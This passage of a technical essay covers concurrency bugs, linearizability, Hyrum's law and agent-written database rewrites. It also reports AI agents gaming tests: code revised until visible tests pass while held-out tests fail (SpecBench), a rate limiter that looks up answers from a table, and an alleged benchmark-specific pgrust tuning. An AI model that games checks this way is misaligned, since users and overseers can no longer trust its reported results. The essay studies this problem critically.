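A data race is a narrower problem, in which two threads (strands of execution within one program) access the same memory at the same time without synchronisation, and at least one of them writes. Synchronisation usually means a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The limiter above has a data race if it keeps the balance in ordinary memory with no lock.

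Rust's ownership types rule out data races before a program runs. While one part of a program holds a reference through which it can change a value, no other part can hold a reference to that value. The Rustonomicon's *Data Races and Race Conditions*, part of Rust's documentation, gives this as the main reason "safe Rust" can't have a data race. If two threads try to add one to a plain shared counter, the compiler rejects the program. The programmer has to put the counter in a lock or use a type that threads can share safely.

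None of this stops the limiter from giving away 12 tokens. *Rust Prevents Data Races, Not Race Conditions*, a post by the Rust consultancy corrode, gives a similar example. Two threads each try to withdraw all $100 from a shared bank account. Each thread takes the lock, checks the balance and releases the lock, then takes the lock again to subtract $100. The threads never access the balance at the same moment, so there is no data race and the program compiles. But both can check the balance before either subtracts, leaving the account at −$100.

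The fix is to take the lock once and hold it from the check through the subtraction. The broken and fixed versions use the same types and lock every access, so the compiler accepts both.

The Rustonomicon says that preventing race conditions in general is "mathematically impossible" for a language that doesn't control the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which thread runs next. That doesn't seem to explain this case well, since holding one lock throughout removes the race under any scheduler. A better explanation, from corrode, is that whether the program is correct depends on what its author intended the locking to achieve. Even in a perfect limiter, timing decides which of Alice's two requests gets the tokens. That is acceptable, but approving both requests is not, and a compiler can't check for this unless somebody writes the rule down.

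Excluding data races is still very useful. In Rust, as in C and C++, a data race is undefined behaviour, so the language sets no requirement on what the program then does. It might store half of one number and half of another. A race condition in safe Rust can produce a wrong answer or hang the program, but it can corrupt memory only in combination with code marked `unsafe`, where some of the compiler's checks don't apply. In the Rustonomicon's example, a program checks that a position lies inside a list, then reads from that position with an unsafe operation that skips the usual bounds check. If another thread changes the position in between, the program reads memory outside the list.

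### What the language has to promise

A lock protects a balance only if the compiler respects it. For decades C had no built-in threads, so programs used a library, typically one that followed the Pthreads standard. Boehm (2005), in *Threads Cannot Be Implemented As a Library*, argued that a library alone could not make threads safe, because the compiler didn't account for them.

One of Boehm's examples can be adapted to the limiter. Suppose it stores eight clients' balances in eight neighbouring bytes. One lock protects Alice's balance and a second protects the other seven. A thread that holds the second lock resets those seven balances to 10. Seven separate writes are slow, so the compiler produces code that reads Alice's byte, combines it with the seven new values, and writes all eight bytes together. With a single thread this is harmless, because Alice's byte keeps the value it already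 had. But if Alice spends 6 tokens between the read and the write, her balance goes back to 10.

Every thread held the right lock, and the source code had no race. The compiler introduced one without breaking any rules. The C standard at the time required only that the program work correctly with one thread. Pthreads forbade simultaneous access to a "memory location", but let each implementation decide how large a location was.

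A second example shows that the rule was circular. Two variables, x and y, start at 0. One thread adds one to y if x is 1, and the other adds one to x if y is 1. As written, neither thread adds anything, so there is no race. But a compiler that analyzes one thread at a time may turn the first instruction into "add one to y, then take it back unless x is 1", and change the second in the same way. Both variables can then end at 1. So whether the program has a race depends on what the compiler may do to it, and programmers can't apply the rule until that is settled.

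Boehm thought this second case unlikely to cause trouble in practice, but had himself run into an intermittent failure from another optimisation. If a loop uses a shared variable many times, the compiler may copy it into a processor register before the loop starts, which means accessing the variable outside the lock.

The remedy is for the language to define which reads and writes a compiler may add. According to AcaWiki's *Threads cannot be implemented as a library*, every major language now covers threads in its specification. C and C++ began doing so in 2011. A proof that a limiter handles simultaneous calls correctly therefore depends on the language's rules for threads and on a compiler that follows them.

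### One at a time, or as good as

Linearizability is the most widely used way to define what overlapping calls may do. Herlihy and Wing start from a history, which is a record of when each call began, when it ended and what it returned. A history is linearizable if its calls fit into a single sequence, one after another, that meets two conditions:

- Each call returns in the sequence what it returned in reality, and the sequence obeys the ordinary contract.
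- If one call ended before another began, it also comes earlier in the sequence.

In other words, each call behaves as if it took effect at one instant between its start and its end.

In the earlier example, Alice made two requests, A and B, for 6 tokens each. If A comes first in the sequence, A gets a yes and B gets a no, because only 4 tokens remain. If B comes first, the answers are reversed. No sequence produces two yeses, so the run that gave away 12 tokens isn't linearizable.

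| Answers to A and B | If the calls overlap | If A ends before B begins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | Allowed | Allowed |
| No and yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Yes and yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No and no | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last row is easy to overlook. Whichever call comes first has 10 tokens available and must succeed, so the limiter must not refuse both requests when they collide, as a cautious programmer might have it do.

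Herlihy and Wing illustrate the definition with a queue. If one caller finishes adding x before another starts to add y, no caller may remove y while x is still in the queue. But a caller may remove x before the call that added it has returned, because the addition may already have taken effect.

If a call never returns, for instance because the machine crashes, the sequence may either include the call with a suitable answer or leave it out. If the limiter crashes while Alice is waiting, her tokens may or may not be gone, and both outcomes are linearizable. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) point out in *Linearizability: A Typo* that the original definition is missing a prime mark, which affects how it treats such calls. They consider the issue increasingly important because some machines now have main memory that survives a power loss.

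A limiter that never returns from any call is therefore linearizable, since the sequence can leave out every call. So is one that deadlocks, with each thread waiting forever for a lock that another thread holds. If calls must return, that has to be specified separately.

Linearizability lets the five clauses of the contract stay as they are. The contract's author adds that the limiter must be linearizable, and each clause then applies at the instant the call takes effect. The simplest way for the programmer to comply is to hold one lock for the whole of `take`, so that calls take effect in the order in which they get the lock. Herlihy and Wing proved that a system is linearizable exactly when each object in it is. If every client's balance is a separate object, a programmer can verify Alice's without thinking about Bob's.

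### Safe calls in an unsafe sequence

That theorem covers individual operations, but programs usually need several. corrode gives an example with an atomic counter, a number that threads can read or write in one indivisible step. Four threads each add one to the counter 100,000 times by reading it and then writing back the number plus one. In two runs, the total came to 305,352 and 168,582 instead of 400,000.

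Every read and every write was linearizable, but two threads can both read 57 and then both write 58, which loses an increment. The counter's specification covers individual reads and writes but doesn't require a read and the write that follows it to happen as a single step. If the threads use `fetch_add`, which reads, adds and writes in a single step, the program gives 400,000 every time.

Callers can avoid such races only if the interface provides the operations they need. If a limiter offered `balance(client)` and `subtract(client, n)` instead of `take`, two callers could each see a balance of 10 and each subtract 6, however carefully the two operations were implemented. `take` prevents this by combining the check with the subtraction, but it doesn't help a caller who must spend tokens from both a user's balance and a company's. If the call for the user succeeds and the call for the company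 fails, the interface has no operation to return the user's tokens.

Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, describe a case from SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. SpiderMonkey keeps a table of the WebAssembly code it has loaded, behind a lock. It also keeps an atomic flag that should be true whenever the table isn't empty. If the flag is false, SpiderMonkey doesn't check whether an access to WebAssembly memory is within bounds. The bug needs these events in this order:

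1. The main thread removes the last piece of code from the table, notes that none remain, and releases the lock.
2. Before the main thread updates the flag, a second thread adds a new piece of code and sets the flag to true.
3. The main thread continues and sets the flag to false, because of the count it made earlier.
4. The second thread accesses memory out of bounds. SpiderMonkey skips the check, and the program crashes.

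The table and the flag each work correctly on their own. The requirement that they agree is not part of either one, so a specification of just the table or just the flag would not mention it.

The shared object can also be outside the program. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds and patches security flaws. It came fourth in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team wrote over 90 percent of its code with help from language models. Several of the system's processes saved their results under the same file name, x.bin, so it sometimes submitted the wrong file as evidence of a flaw. Ownership types could not have caught this, because the processes shared a disk but no memory. The team fixed the problem by giving each process its own path.

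Another part of the system froze after a few hours because of a deadlock. The team replaced the locks with a ready-made table that many threads can use safely. This fixes the deadlock, but any code that relied on a lock to run several table operations as a single unit would lose that protection. Sheng and colleagues don't report whether a person or a model wrote the faulty lines, but they say debugging was much harder because they knew the code less well than code they had written themselves.

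### When a program tosses coins

Programmers often reason about shared objects as if they were atomic, meaning that each operation actually happens in an instant, and then use linearizable objects in the program. This substitution preserves the set of possible results, but Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011) showed in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* that it can change their probabilities.

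In one example, a register holds the number 1. One process writes 2, then tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and 2 and writes the result. Another process reads the register once. An adversary controls the timing and tries to make the average value read as low as possible.

With an atomic register, the adversary can't get the average below 1. If the reader goes first, it gets 1. If it goes last, it gets 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 1. Watching the coin doesn't help the adversary, because the register already holds 2 by the time of the toss, and if the coin also gives 2, it's too late for the reader to get anything lower.

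Now replace the atomic register with a known linearizable one made of three bits, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The register's value is the number of the lowest bit that is set to 1. To write v, a process sets bit v and then clears the bits below it. To read, a process looks upwards from bit 0 until it finds a bit that is set, then looks back down in case a lower one has been set since. The adversary can arrange the following:

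1. The reader sees that bit 0 is clear and bit 1 is set, and pauses.
2. The writer writes 2, tosses the coin and writes the result.
3. The reader resumes by looking at bit 0 again. If the coin gave 0, the bit is now set and the reader returns 0. If the coin gave 2, the bit is still clear and the reader returns 1.

The average is now 1/2. The adversary fixed the timing in advance and never looked at the coin.

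Both outcomes are linearizable, because a read that returns 0 fits after the two writes and a read that returns 1 fits before them. The flaw is that a coin toss during the read determines where in the sequence the read belongs. Linearizability is a property of individual histories, so it can't constrain probabilities, which depend on the whole set of histories. Requirements on probabilities are hyperproperties, like secrecy.

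Golab and colleagues' fix is strong linearizability. It requires a rule that assigns a sequence to every history, including unfinished ones. As a history continues, the rule can add to its sequence only at the end.

The three-bit register fails this test. Once the writer has finished writing 2, the sequence must already contain that write, even though the writer hasn't tossed the coin. If the read comes before that write, it has to return 1, which is wrong if the coin gives 0. Otherwise, the read has to come after the write and can't return 1, which is wrong if the coin gives 2.

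Golab and colleagues proved that strongly linearizable objects give no more power than atomic objects to an adversary who sees each coin toss immediately, and that in general no weaker condition guarantees this. Oddly, they found no such condition for a weaker adversary, who can't intervene between a process's coin toss and its next operation on a shared object. For some programs, natural implementations of a shared counter from common hardware operations always give this adversary more power than an atomic counter would.

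This matters only when a program makes random choices and an attacker can influence its timing, so few ordinary programs are affected. A limiter that holds one lock throughout each call is strongly linearizable anyway, because each call's place in the order is final once it has acquired the lock.

### How often do models write such bugs?

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 problems that each require a multithreaded Java program. Of these, 43 come from a standard textbook, and the other 72 are variants that Gemini wrote and the researchers checked.

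Running such a program a few times proves little, because the result may depend on the order in which the threads run their steps. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Huang and colleagues therefore used Java Pathfinder, a model checker that works through the possible orderings systematically. To keep the number of orderings manageable, the problems use limited numbers of threads and repetitions. The checker also stops when it reaches a time limit or ten times the depth the reference solution needs.

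| Model | Solved on one try | Solved within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.39% | 91.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.83% | 79.13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.09% | 73.91% |
| GPT-4o | 60.00% | 82.61% |

The column for three tries counts a problem as solved if any of the three programs passed. The extra tries help a user only if they have a checker that can pick out a correct program.

Across the models' first tries, 1,279 of 2,645 programs didn't compile, 77 had race conditions and 68 had deadlocks. (The paper's figures for individual models add up to 71 and 47, so these totals are approximate.) The best models make few compile errors, so concurrency bugs account for a larger share of their failures. GPT-5, for example, had 2 compile errors, 6 race conditions and 2 deadlocks.

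Some of the failures are doubtful. The checker crashed or ran out of resources on 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failed programs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these may contain no bug. The paper's example deadlock report shows idle worker threads waiting for new tasks, which looks more like a forgotten shutdown command than two threads blocking each other.

The bugs the checker misses matter more. CONCUR uses "race condition" to mean a data race, since its detector looks for unsynchronised access to shared variables. A Java limiter that locked the balance once to check it and again to subtract from it could give away 12 tokens, but it would pass because it has no data race, deadlock or error that stops the program. Java Pathfinder could catch the bug, but somebody would first have to add an assertion to the code, such as that the balance never drops below zero. The checker also misses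 livelocks, in which threads keep running without making progress, and any bug beyond its limits.

The researchers inspected 115 of the 829 passing programs by hand and found 106 correct. Of the other nine, four passed the wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one had incomplete classes. In one of the programs whose threads never interacted, each thread created its own copy of the object they were supposed to share, which avoided races but did not meet the task's requirements.

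All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The results from 2026 are about finding concurrency bugs in existing code.

### Finding and repairing races

Zhang and colleagues built REINS, in which an agent studies a program, guesses where a race might be, and writes a plan listing the few events that must happen in a certain order to trigger it. A controlled scheduler then runs the program, enforcing that order and leaving all other timing to chance. For the Firefox bug, the plan needed only four events in sequence and one condition on the flag. If the run doesn't fail as expected, the agent revises the plan or drops its guess.

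On three public collections of bugs, REINS found more bugs than existing schedulers did in the same time. On the largest collection, it found 38 more than the best of them. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, whose developers have confirmed three. But it looks only for races that end in a visible failure, such as a crash or a hang. Zhang and colleagues exclude programs that finish normally with a wrong result, as the limiter does when it returns yes twice.

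An agent can use linearizability as a standard for such silent errors. *Mizzle* (2026) presents a logic for proving that a concurrent program can misbehave, and uses it to certify bugs with the help of agents.

Repair is harder to judge. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes ConFixAgent, which exposes a bug with Java Pathfinder, removes code that can't be involved, and asks a model for a fix. It repaired 29 of 33 bugs that weren't deadlocks, but only 4 of 10 deadlocks. Over five runs it fixed 76 percent on average, compared with 40 percent for SWE-agent, a general coding agent. When the model was given all the code, including the irrelevant parts, ConFixAgent's rate fell to 62 percent.

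These figures come from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. The selection of bugs also made the task easier, because Li and colleagues left out programs too long for the model and bugs that Java Pathfinder couldn't detect. *DR.FIX* (2025) describes a tool for a less selective setting. It combines language models with program analysis to fix data races in large industrial Go codebases.

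People disagree about which races need fixing. Li and colleagues cite studies that found most data races to be benign, while corrode quotes the programmer Raph Levien's view that benign ones probably don't exist. The disagreement may be mostly due to the programming language. Li and colleagues work on Java, which defines what a program with a data race may do, because its designers wanted to limit the damage from untrusted code. In C or Rust the same race is undefined behaviour, so nobody can safely call it harmless.

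A repair for a race can also make things worse. PFIX, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, introduced a deadlock into two of the programs it tried to fix. To catch bad repairs, Li and colleagues ran each repaired program 100 times with random timing and reviewed the changes by hand. The review probably matters more, because 100 runs would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of exposing a bug that appeared in, for example, one run out of 20,000.

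## What happens when callers depend on behaviour nobody specified?

A caller's program can break even when the code it calls satisfies its contract, because the caller may depend on something the code only happens to do. The lookup contract lets a search for 7 in the list 7, 4, 7 return either the first position or the third. Suppose the implementation has always searched from the front, and somebody uses it to find each customer's earliest order. That works, so nobody rereads the contract. Then a new implementation searches from the back. It also satisfies the contract, but the caller's program now reports each customer's latest order as the earliest.

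### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, spent years changing C++ libraries that other teams used, and found that even the simplest change could make some distant system fail. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, it doesn't matter what the contract promises, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". His colleague Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law.

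The blog post *Hyrum's Law* (2022) borrows an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*. A hash table computes where to store each element from the element's contents, which makes elements quick to find. It doesn't guarantee the order in which it lists them, but in practice the same code often lists the same elements in the same order every time. A caller passes the list to a web page, users get used to the order, and a tester records it as the expected output. If somebody then improves the formula that places the elements, the order changes and the test fails.

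Callers can also come to depend on the wording of error messages. Suppose an operation reports every failure as a sentence, such as "client not found", and provides no error code. Code that creates missing clients then has to search the text for "not found", and it breaks when somebody rewords the message to "no such client".

The definition of satisfying a specification doesn't mention callers. Let works(C) be the set of behaviours with which all the callers C work properly. Everybody would like this to hold:

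behaviours(P) ⊆ allowed(S) ⊆ works(C)

Tests and proofs of an implementation address the first inclusion. The second requires callers to work with any behaviour the specification allows. Hardly anyone checks this, because most callers have only run against one implementation. Each new caller can shrink works(C) but never enlarge it. In the extreme case, it shrinks to exactly what the current implementation does, and then any change, even a bug fix, breaks somebody's program.

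A fresh implementation is therefore riskier than a revision. A programmer who speeds up one operation changes a few of the choices that the contract leaves open, but a model that rewrites the whole program from the contract makes all of those choices again, and the contract doesn't record which ones callers depend on.

### What the C standard leaves open

Language standards are unusual in labelling much of what they leave open. The C standard uses three categories:

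| Category | What the standard requires | Example | What a programmer can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | One of several outcomes, and the compiler needn't document which | The order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments | Getting one of the outcomes, perhaps a different one each time |
| Implementation-defined | One of several outcomes, and the compiler's documentation must state which | The size of an int, the ordinary whole-number type | The documented choice, with that compiler |
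| Undefined | Nothing | Adding two ints whose sum doesn't fit in an int | Nothing |

(C's "unspecified" is narrower than the usual sense of the word, which covers anything observable that a specification neither requires nor forbids, including running time.)

Undefined behaviour is the most dangerous because compilers assume it never happens. Suppose a programmer wants to handle 100 items from position `start` and adds a safety check in case the sum is too large:

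```
int end = start + 100;
if (end < start) return ERROR;
```

A 32-bit int can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `start` is 2,147,483,600, most processors wrap `start + 100` round to −2,147,483,596. That is less than `start`, so the check appears to work. But the standard makes such an overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume that `start + 100` is always greater than `start`. It can then delete the check, because the condition would always be false. Compilers often do this only when optimising, so a test compiled without optimisation may pass.

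In 2007 a programmer reported almost exactly this to the developers of the GCC compiler, who closed the report as invalid. The compiler had followed the standard, and the programmer had relied on what the processor did. The safe version tests whether `start` is greater than 2,147,483,647 − 100 before adding.

GCC also has an option that makes overflow wrap round, and PostgreSQL's developers compile their database with it. Their code therefore relies on a guarantee that the C standard doesn't give, and anyone who translates it using only the standard could get the overflow cases wrong.

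### A correct algorithm on 32-bit numbers

In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who wrote much of Java's standard library, announced on Google's research blog that nearly all binary searches were broken, including his own. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the value. It repeats this until it finds the value or runs out of elements. The faulty line computes the middle position:

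mid = (low + high) / 2

A binary search for a value near the end of a list of 1.5 billion elements, in positions 0 to 1,499,999,999, first checks the middle position, 749,999,999. The value lies beyond it, so low becomes 750,000,000. Now low + high is 2,249,999,999, which is too large for a 32-bit integer, so Java wraps it round to −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives −1,022,483,648 as the next middle position, and trying to read the element there causes an error.

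The repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1,124,999,999 and never exceeds high.

Bloch's code resembled a version in Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* that Bentley had proved correct. The algorithm is correct for mathematical integers, where adding two positive numbers always gives a larger one. The bug was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program, because few people had lists of a billion elements.

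The search calls `+` and assumed that the sum would not wrap round, which nobody had guaranteed. Java specifies exactly how `+` wraps round, so the fault was not in the language. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would have rejected the line, while one that treats integers as unbounded would have accepted it. Bloch could also have kept the line and added a precondition limiting the list to a billion elements, though callers with longer lists would then need another search.

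### The right rows, 20,000 times slower

Callers also depend on speed, which specifications rarely cover. Early in 2026, the post *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code*, on the blog KatanaQuant, examined a language model's Rust rewrite of the database SQLite. The rewrite compiled and passed its own tests. In the post's benchmark on a table of 100 rows, lookups by primary key, the column that identifies each row, took 0.09 milliseconds in SQLite and 1,815.43 milliseconds in the rewrite, about 20,000 times as long.

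Part of the cause was in the query planner, which decides how to fetch the rows for a query. SQLite normally stores a table as a tree ordered by a hidden row number called `rowid`. If a programmer declares a column `id` as INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, SQLite treats `id` as another name for that row number. SQLite can then find the row where `id` is 5 by going straight down the tree.

The rewrite also had a working tree search, but its planner used it only when a query referred to the row number as `rowid` or one of two built-in synonyms. The planner didn't check whether `id` was another name for the row number, so it read the table row by row. SQLite does this check in only a few lines of code.

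The planner's mistake can't explain the whole slowdown. In a table of 100 rows, a scan reads at most 100 rows and a tree search makes about 7 comparisons, a ratio of roughly 14. Most of the rest must come from overheads. The post lists several, such as copying the parsed query each time and allocating new memory for every page of data read, and each looks like a cautious choice on its own.

Like Spolsky's slow SQL queries, the rewrite returned the right rows, so tests that checked only the rows passed. SQLite's documentation does explain that lookups by row number are fast, but a test suite has to measure their speed to check this.

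Another AI-written database has the other kind of failure, a wrong result. *building sqlite with a small swarm* describes how Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote a SQLite-like engine of about 19,000 lines. It passes 282 tests that the models also wrote, but its creator didn't run SQLite's official tests because it would certainly fail them. A commenter objected that joining NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, to the text "hello" should not produce "NULLhello". SQL requires the result to be NULL. Comparing the engine's output with SQLite's would expose that mistake, but would expose a slow lookup only if somebody also compared the times.

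### PostgreSQL in Rust

Michael Malis and Jason Seibel used coding agents to produce pgrust, a Rust version of the database PostgreSQL. In their launch note, *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*, they describe the plan as keeping PostgreSQL's behaviour "as the oracle", meaning the standard of correctness. Malis writes in *Postgres in Rust* that it took four attempts and about $100,000.

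In the first attempt, agents added one feature at a time, and after about four weeks 96 percent of PostgreSQL's regression tests passed. Many of the remaining tests covered the planner. PostgreSQL represents the plan for "names of users over 30" as a single object that holds the table, the condition and the wanted column. The agents' version used three nested objects. The two forms mean the same thing, but many functions in PostgreSQL are written to take the single object. Dozens of small differences like this kept Malis from fitting PostgreSQL's planner into the new program, and he feared there were more in backups and replication. Hyrum's law had applied inside one program, because its parts depended on each other's unspecified behaviour.

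In the second attempt, the c2rust tool mechanically translated the C code into 5.3 million lines of Rust. The result passed every regression test, ran about as fast as PostgreSQL, and kept the binary layout that existing extensions need. But it was essentially C in Rust syntax, full of `unsafe` code and too awkward to improve.

Agents then rewrote the translation piece by piece. In the third attempt, they had to guess the interfaces of pieces that hadn't been written yet. One PostgreSQL type became a reference in some places and a plain number in others, and about ten thousand connections between pieces no longer matched. In the fourth attempt, the agents checked the connections as they went and succeeded.

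The published result passed all the regression tests, as the mechanical translation had. The tests couldn't detect that it was about eight times slower than PostgreSQL or that it couldn't run existing PostgreSQL extensions.

Ruohang Feng, founder of the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, examined the project in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (2026). He had Claude compare 18 of the project's test files with the official ones. All 18 matched, and the score of 46,066 passing queries looked genuine to him. He argues that a "clean-room" rewrite failed because it discarded thirty years of accumulated behaviour, and that translation succeeded because it imported that behaviour. "Clean-room" is the wrong term, because the agents in the first attempt could read PostgreSQL's source code. However, they failed to keep its internal structure, which supports a milder version of his argument.

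Feng's second example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Its developers used agents to move it from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with a test suite that worked on both versions. The Rust version still had 19 regressions. Unlike pgrust, Bun already had users who would notice such faults and a team used to fixing them.

### Was the data on the disk?

When pgrust reached the front page of Hacker News, a programmer asked whether fsync was on. Operating systems usually hold newly written data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, and a power cut during that time destroys it. A database calls fsync to force the data onto the disk before confirming that a transaction is complete. This takes time, so a database that skips it looks faster.

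The regression tests couldn't settle the question. Feng found that the test script starts the server with fsync off. This is normal, because test data is disposable, but it means a database that never forced anything to disk could pass all 46,066 queries.

This differs from the slow SQLite lookup because PostgreSQL does promise that completed transactions survive a crash. Callers can't observe whether they do until a machine crashes. None of this is evidence that pgrust loses data, and the code that agents translated from PostgreSQL has probably kept the calls to fsync. New storage code is more of a concern because it has no original to copy from. *pgrust v0.4-beta* (Malis, 2026) announced that the project's new column-based storage can now handle writes. Malis and Seibel have hired the testing company Antithesis to see how pgrust handles faults.

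People make the same mistake without AI. *reBonsaiDb performance update* reports that BonsaiDb's developer published benchmarks and later learned that `flush()` had never triggered an fsync. Adding the fsync didn't seem to slow the database, because the benchmarks ran on an in-memory file system. On a real disk, it slowed the database so much that the developer wondered whether to continue the project.

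PostgreSQL misused fsync for about twenty years. If fsync reported an error, PostgreSQL would call it again later and treat a success as proof that the data was safe. But Linux could discard the unwritten data after the first error and then report success on the next call. PostgreSQL's developers, who learned of this in 2018, had relied on behaviour that Linux had never guaranteed, and no regression test had revealed the mistake.

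### Putting speed in the specification

One remedy for slow code is to specify how fast it must be. Running time depends on the computer and on what else it is doing, so a test with a strict limit in milliseconds fails at random, and one with a generous limit misses a lot of slow code. Specifying how the work may grow with the amount of data is more reliable. If a table grows from 100 rows to 10,000, a tree search goes from about 7 comparisons to 14, while a scan reads 100 times as many rows. A test that counted the rows each lookup read would have caught the SQLite rewrite's scan on any computer. It would have missed the overheads, which need a separate limit on time.

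The C++ standard makes promises about the performance of its library as well as its behaviour. Sorting n items, for example, must take a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n log n. Such promises limit the choices of later implementers. The standard also requires its hash table to keep each element at the same address in memory, which, together with rules about the table's internal structure, effectively excludes several faster designs.

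Models can write fast code when someone asks for it. *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* (malisper, 2026) reports that pgrust 0.2 ran ten times faster than its predecessor and 30 percent faster than PostgreSQL on transactions. These figures roughly agree, since a program eight times slower than PostgreSQL would become 25 percent faster than it after a tenfold speedup. By the time *Postgres in Rust* described the first version, the faster one had already cost another $200,000, twice as much as all the work before it.

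A speed requirement also encourages code that meets it only in the cases somebody measures. pgrust's claims to beat the analytical database ClickHouse rest on ClickBench, a benchmark of 43 queries. In *Remove pgrust*, alexey-milovidov, who develops ClickHouse and so is not neutral, proposed deleting pgrust's entry, alleging that its results came from code written specifically for those queries. Such code would satisfy a specification that listed 43 queries and a time limit for each. Randomly generated queries would make the requirement harder to meet this way, but they would also make results harder to compare from year to year.

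### Comparing with the original

A rewrite has an advantage over new software because the old program can serve as the specification, as Keles proposed. Testers can use differential testing, as they do with compilers, running both programs on the same inputs and investigating every difference.

Malis and Seibel ran the C and Rust versions of many functions on millions of inputs. For more than 1,000 other functions, they proved that the two versions had the same logic. After two weeks, they had covered about 15 percent of pgrust and found about 100 bugs, even though pgrust had already passed the whole regression suite. If the rest of the code is similar, it contains over 500 more bugs.

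The comparison also revealed about 20 bugs in PostgreSQL. One was in code that divides points on a plane into quarters around a centre. Because of rounding errors, a point could be neither above the centre, nor below it, nor level with it. Somebody then has to decide whether the rewrite should copy such a bug, because fixing it may break a caller that depends on the wrong answer.

Harmless differences take up time too. SQL lets a database return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so two correct databases can return rows in different orders for nearly every query. Testers can sort both results before comparing them, but they have to write a similar rule for each permitted difference that matters. If they insist on identical output instead, they make the old program's accidental behaviour a requirement. Many of PostgreSQL's regression tests record the query plan as well as the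 rows returned, so a rewrite that used a different but equally good plan would fail them.

The method finds differences only in the properties that somebody compares. Two databases can agree on every row while one takes 20,000 times as long or loses its data in a power cut. Timing both programs is easy, but cutting the power in the middle of thousands of transactions takes special equipment or a simulator, so people often leave that test out. Comparing results also covers only a sample of the possible inputs. The binary search would have passed millions of random comparisons on lists of ordinary length.

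### Randomising what nobody promised

The third remedy is to have the implementation deliberately vary everything its contract leaves open, so that callers who depend on one particular choice find out early, usually in their own tests.

The programming language Go's specification leaves the iteration order of hash tables open, and Go starts each loop over a table at a random place. A caller who assumes a fixed order will probably see a failure within the first few runs. Google's Go library for protocol buffers, a format for exchanging data, similarly varies its error messages. Some builds put an ordinary space after the prefix "proto:" and others put a non-breaking space, which looks the same to a reader but breaks programs that compare the text.

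An implementation of the lookup contract could pick at random among the positions where the value occurs. The program meant to find each customer's earliest order would then have failed within days of being written.

This takes little computing time, but it makes bugs harder to reproduce. A program that fails for one order in fifty may pass its tests today and crash tomorrow, so the programmer needs a way to replay the order that caused the crash. Some software also has to produce identical output each time, for example so that others can confirm that a published program came from its published source. Programmers writing such software have to sort the elements first, which takes extra time.

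Randomising unspecified behaviour works best before anyone depends on the interface. Adding it to a library that has been in use for ten years breaks, all at once, every caller that a rewrite might have broken. Randomising also suits some behaviours much better than others. Shuffling the order of a list adds almost no overhead, but making a fast lookup randomly slow so that callers don't come to expect speed would harm the people it was meant to protect.

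Callers can also come to depend on the randomness. Some Go programmers loop over a hash table and stop at the first element as an easy way to pick one at random. Go doesn't guarantee that every element is equally likely to come first, and in practice some are more likely than others.

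## Can a test suite stand in for the specification?

Few projects have a formal contract, but most have tests. A common way to use a coding agent is to give it a test suite and let it work until everything passes. The suite then acts as a specification, but it constrains the program only on the inputs it contains. For a specification S and a suite T, a pass establishes that

behaviours(P), on the inputs in T ⊆ allowed(S)

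A rate limiter could pass its 50 tests by looking up the right answers in a table, while allowing all other requests.

Tests are good evidence when they are an independent sample of how people will use the program. Suppose a program goes wrong in 1 percent of uses, and a tester picks 300 uses at random. The chance that all 300 go right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so passing all of them suggests that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. But this reasoning holds only if the tests had no influence on the program. If an agent revises the program until those 300 tests pass, they will pass no matter how often the program fails in other uses. Held-out tests restore the independence, because people keep them from whoever writes the code and use them only to judge it.

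### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests to measure how much the score on a visible test suite overstates an agent's performance. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and the visible test suite, which it can run any number of times.

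Most visible tests cover a single feature. For a SQL database, one test joins two tables, another groups rows, and another filters the groups. The held-out tests combine features, for instance in a query that does all three. The specification warns that people will use the software this way, and a reference implementation passes both suites. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

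The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, for a total of about 2,000 runs. In each run, an outer loop repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions and selected which to develop further. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores averaged between 43 and 48 points under each of the three loops tested. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though no model's gap was zero.

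The gap was also larger for longer programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The number of visible tests didn't grow with the programs. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the programs in the second group are about nine times as long. The agent therefore had about ten tests per thousand lines on the small tasks and about one on the large ones. This thinner coverage may explain some of the growth in the gap, and the gap might grow less for a team that wrote more tests as its program grew.

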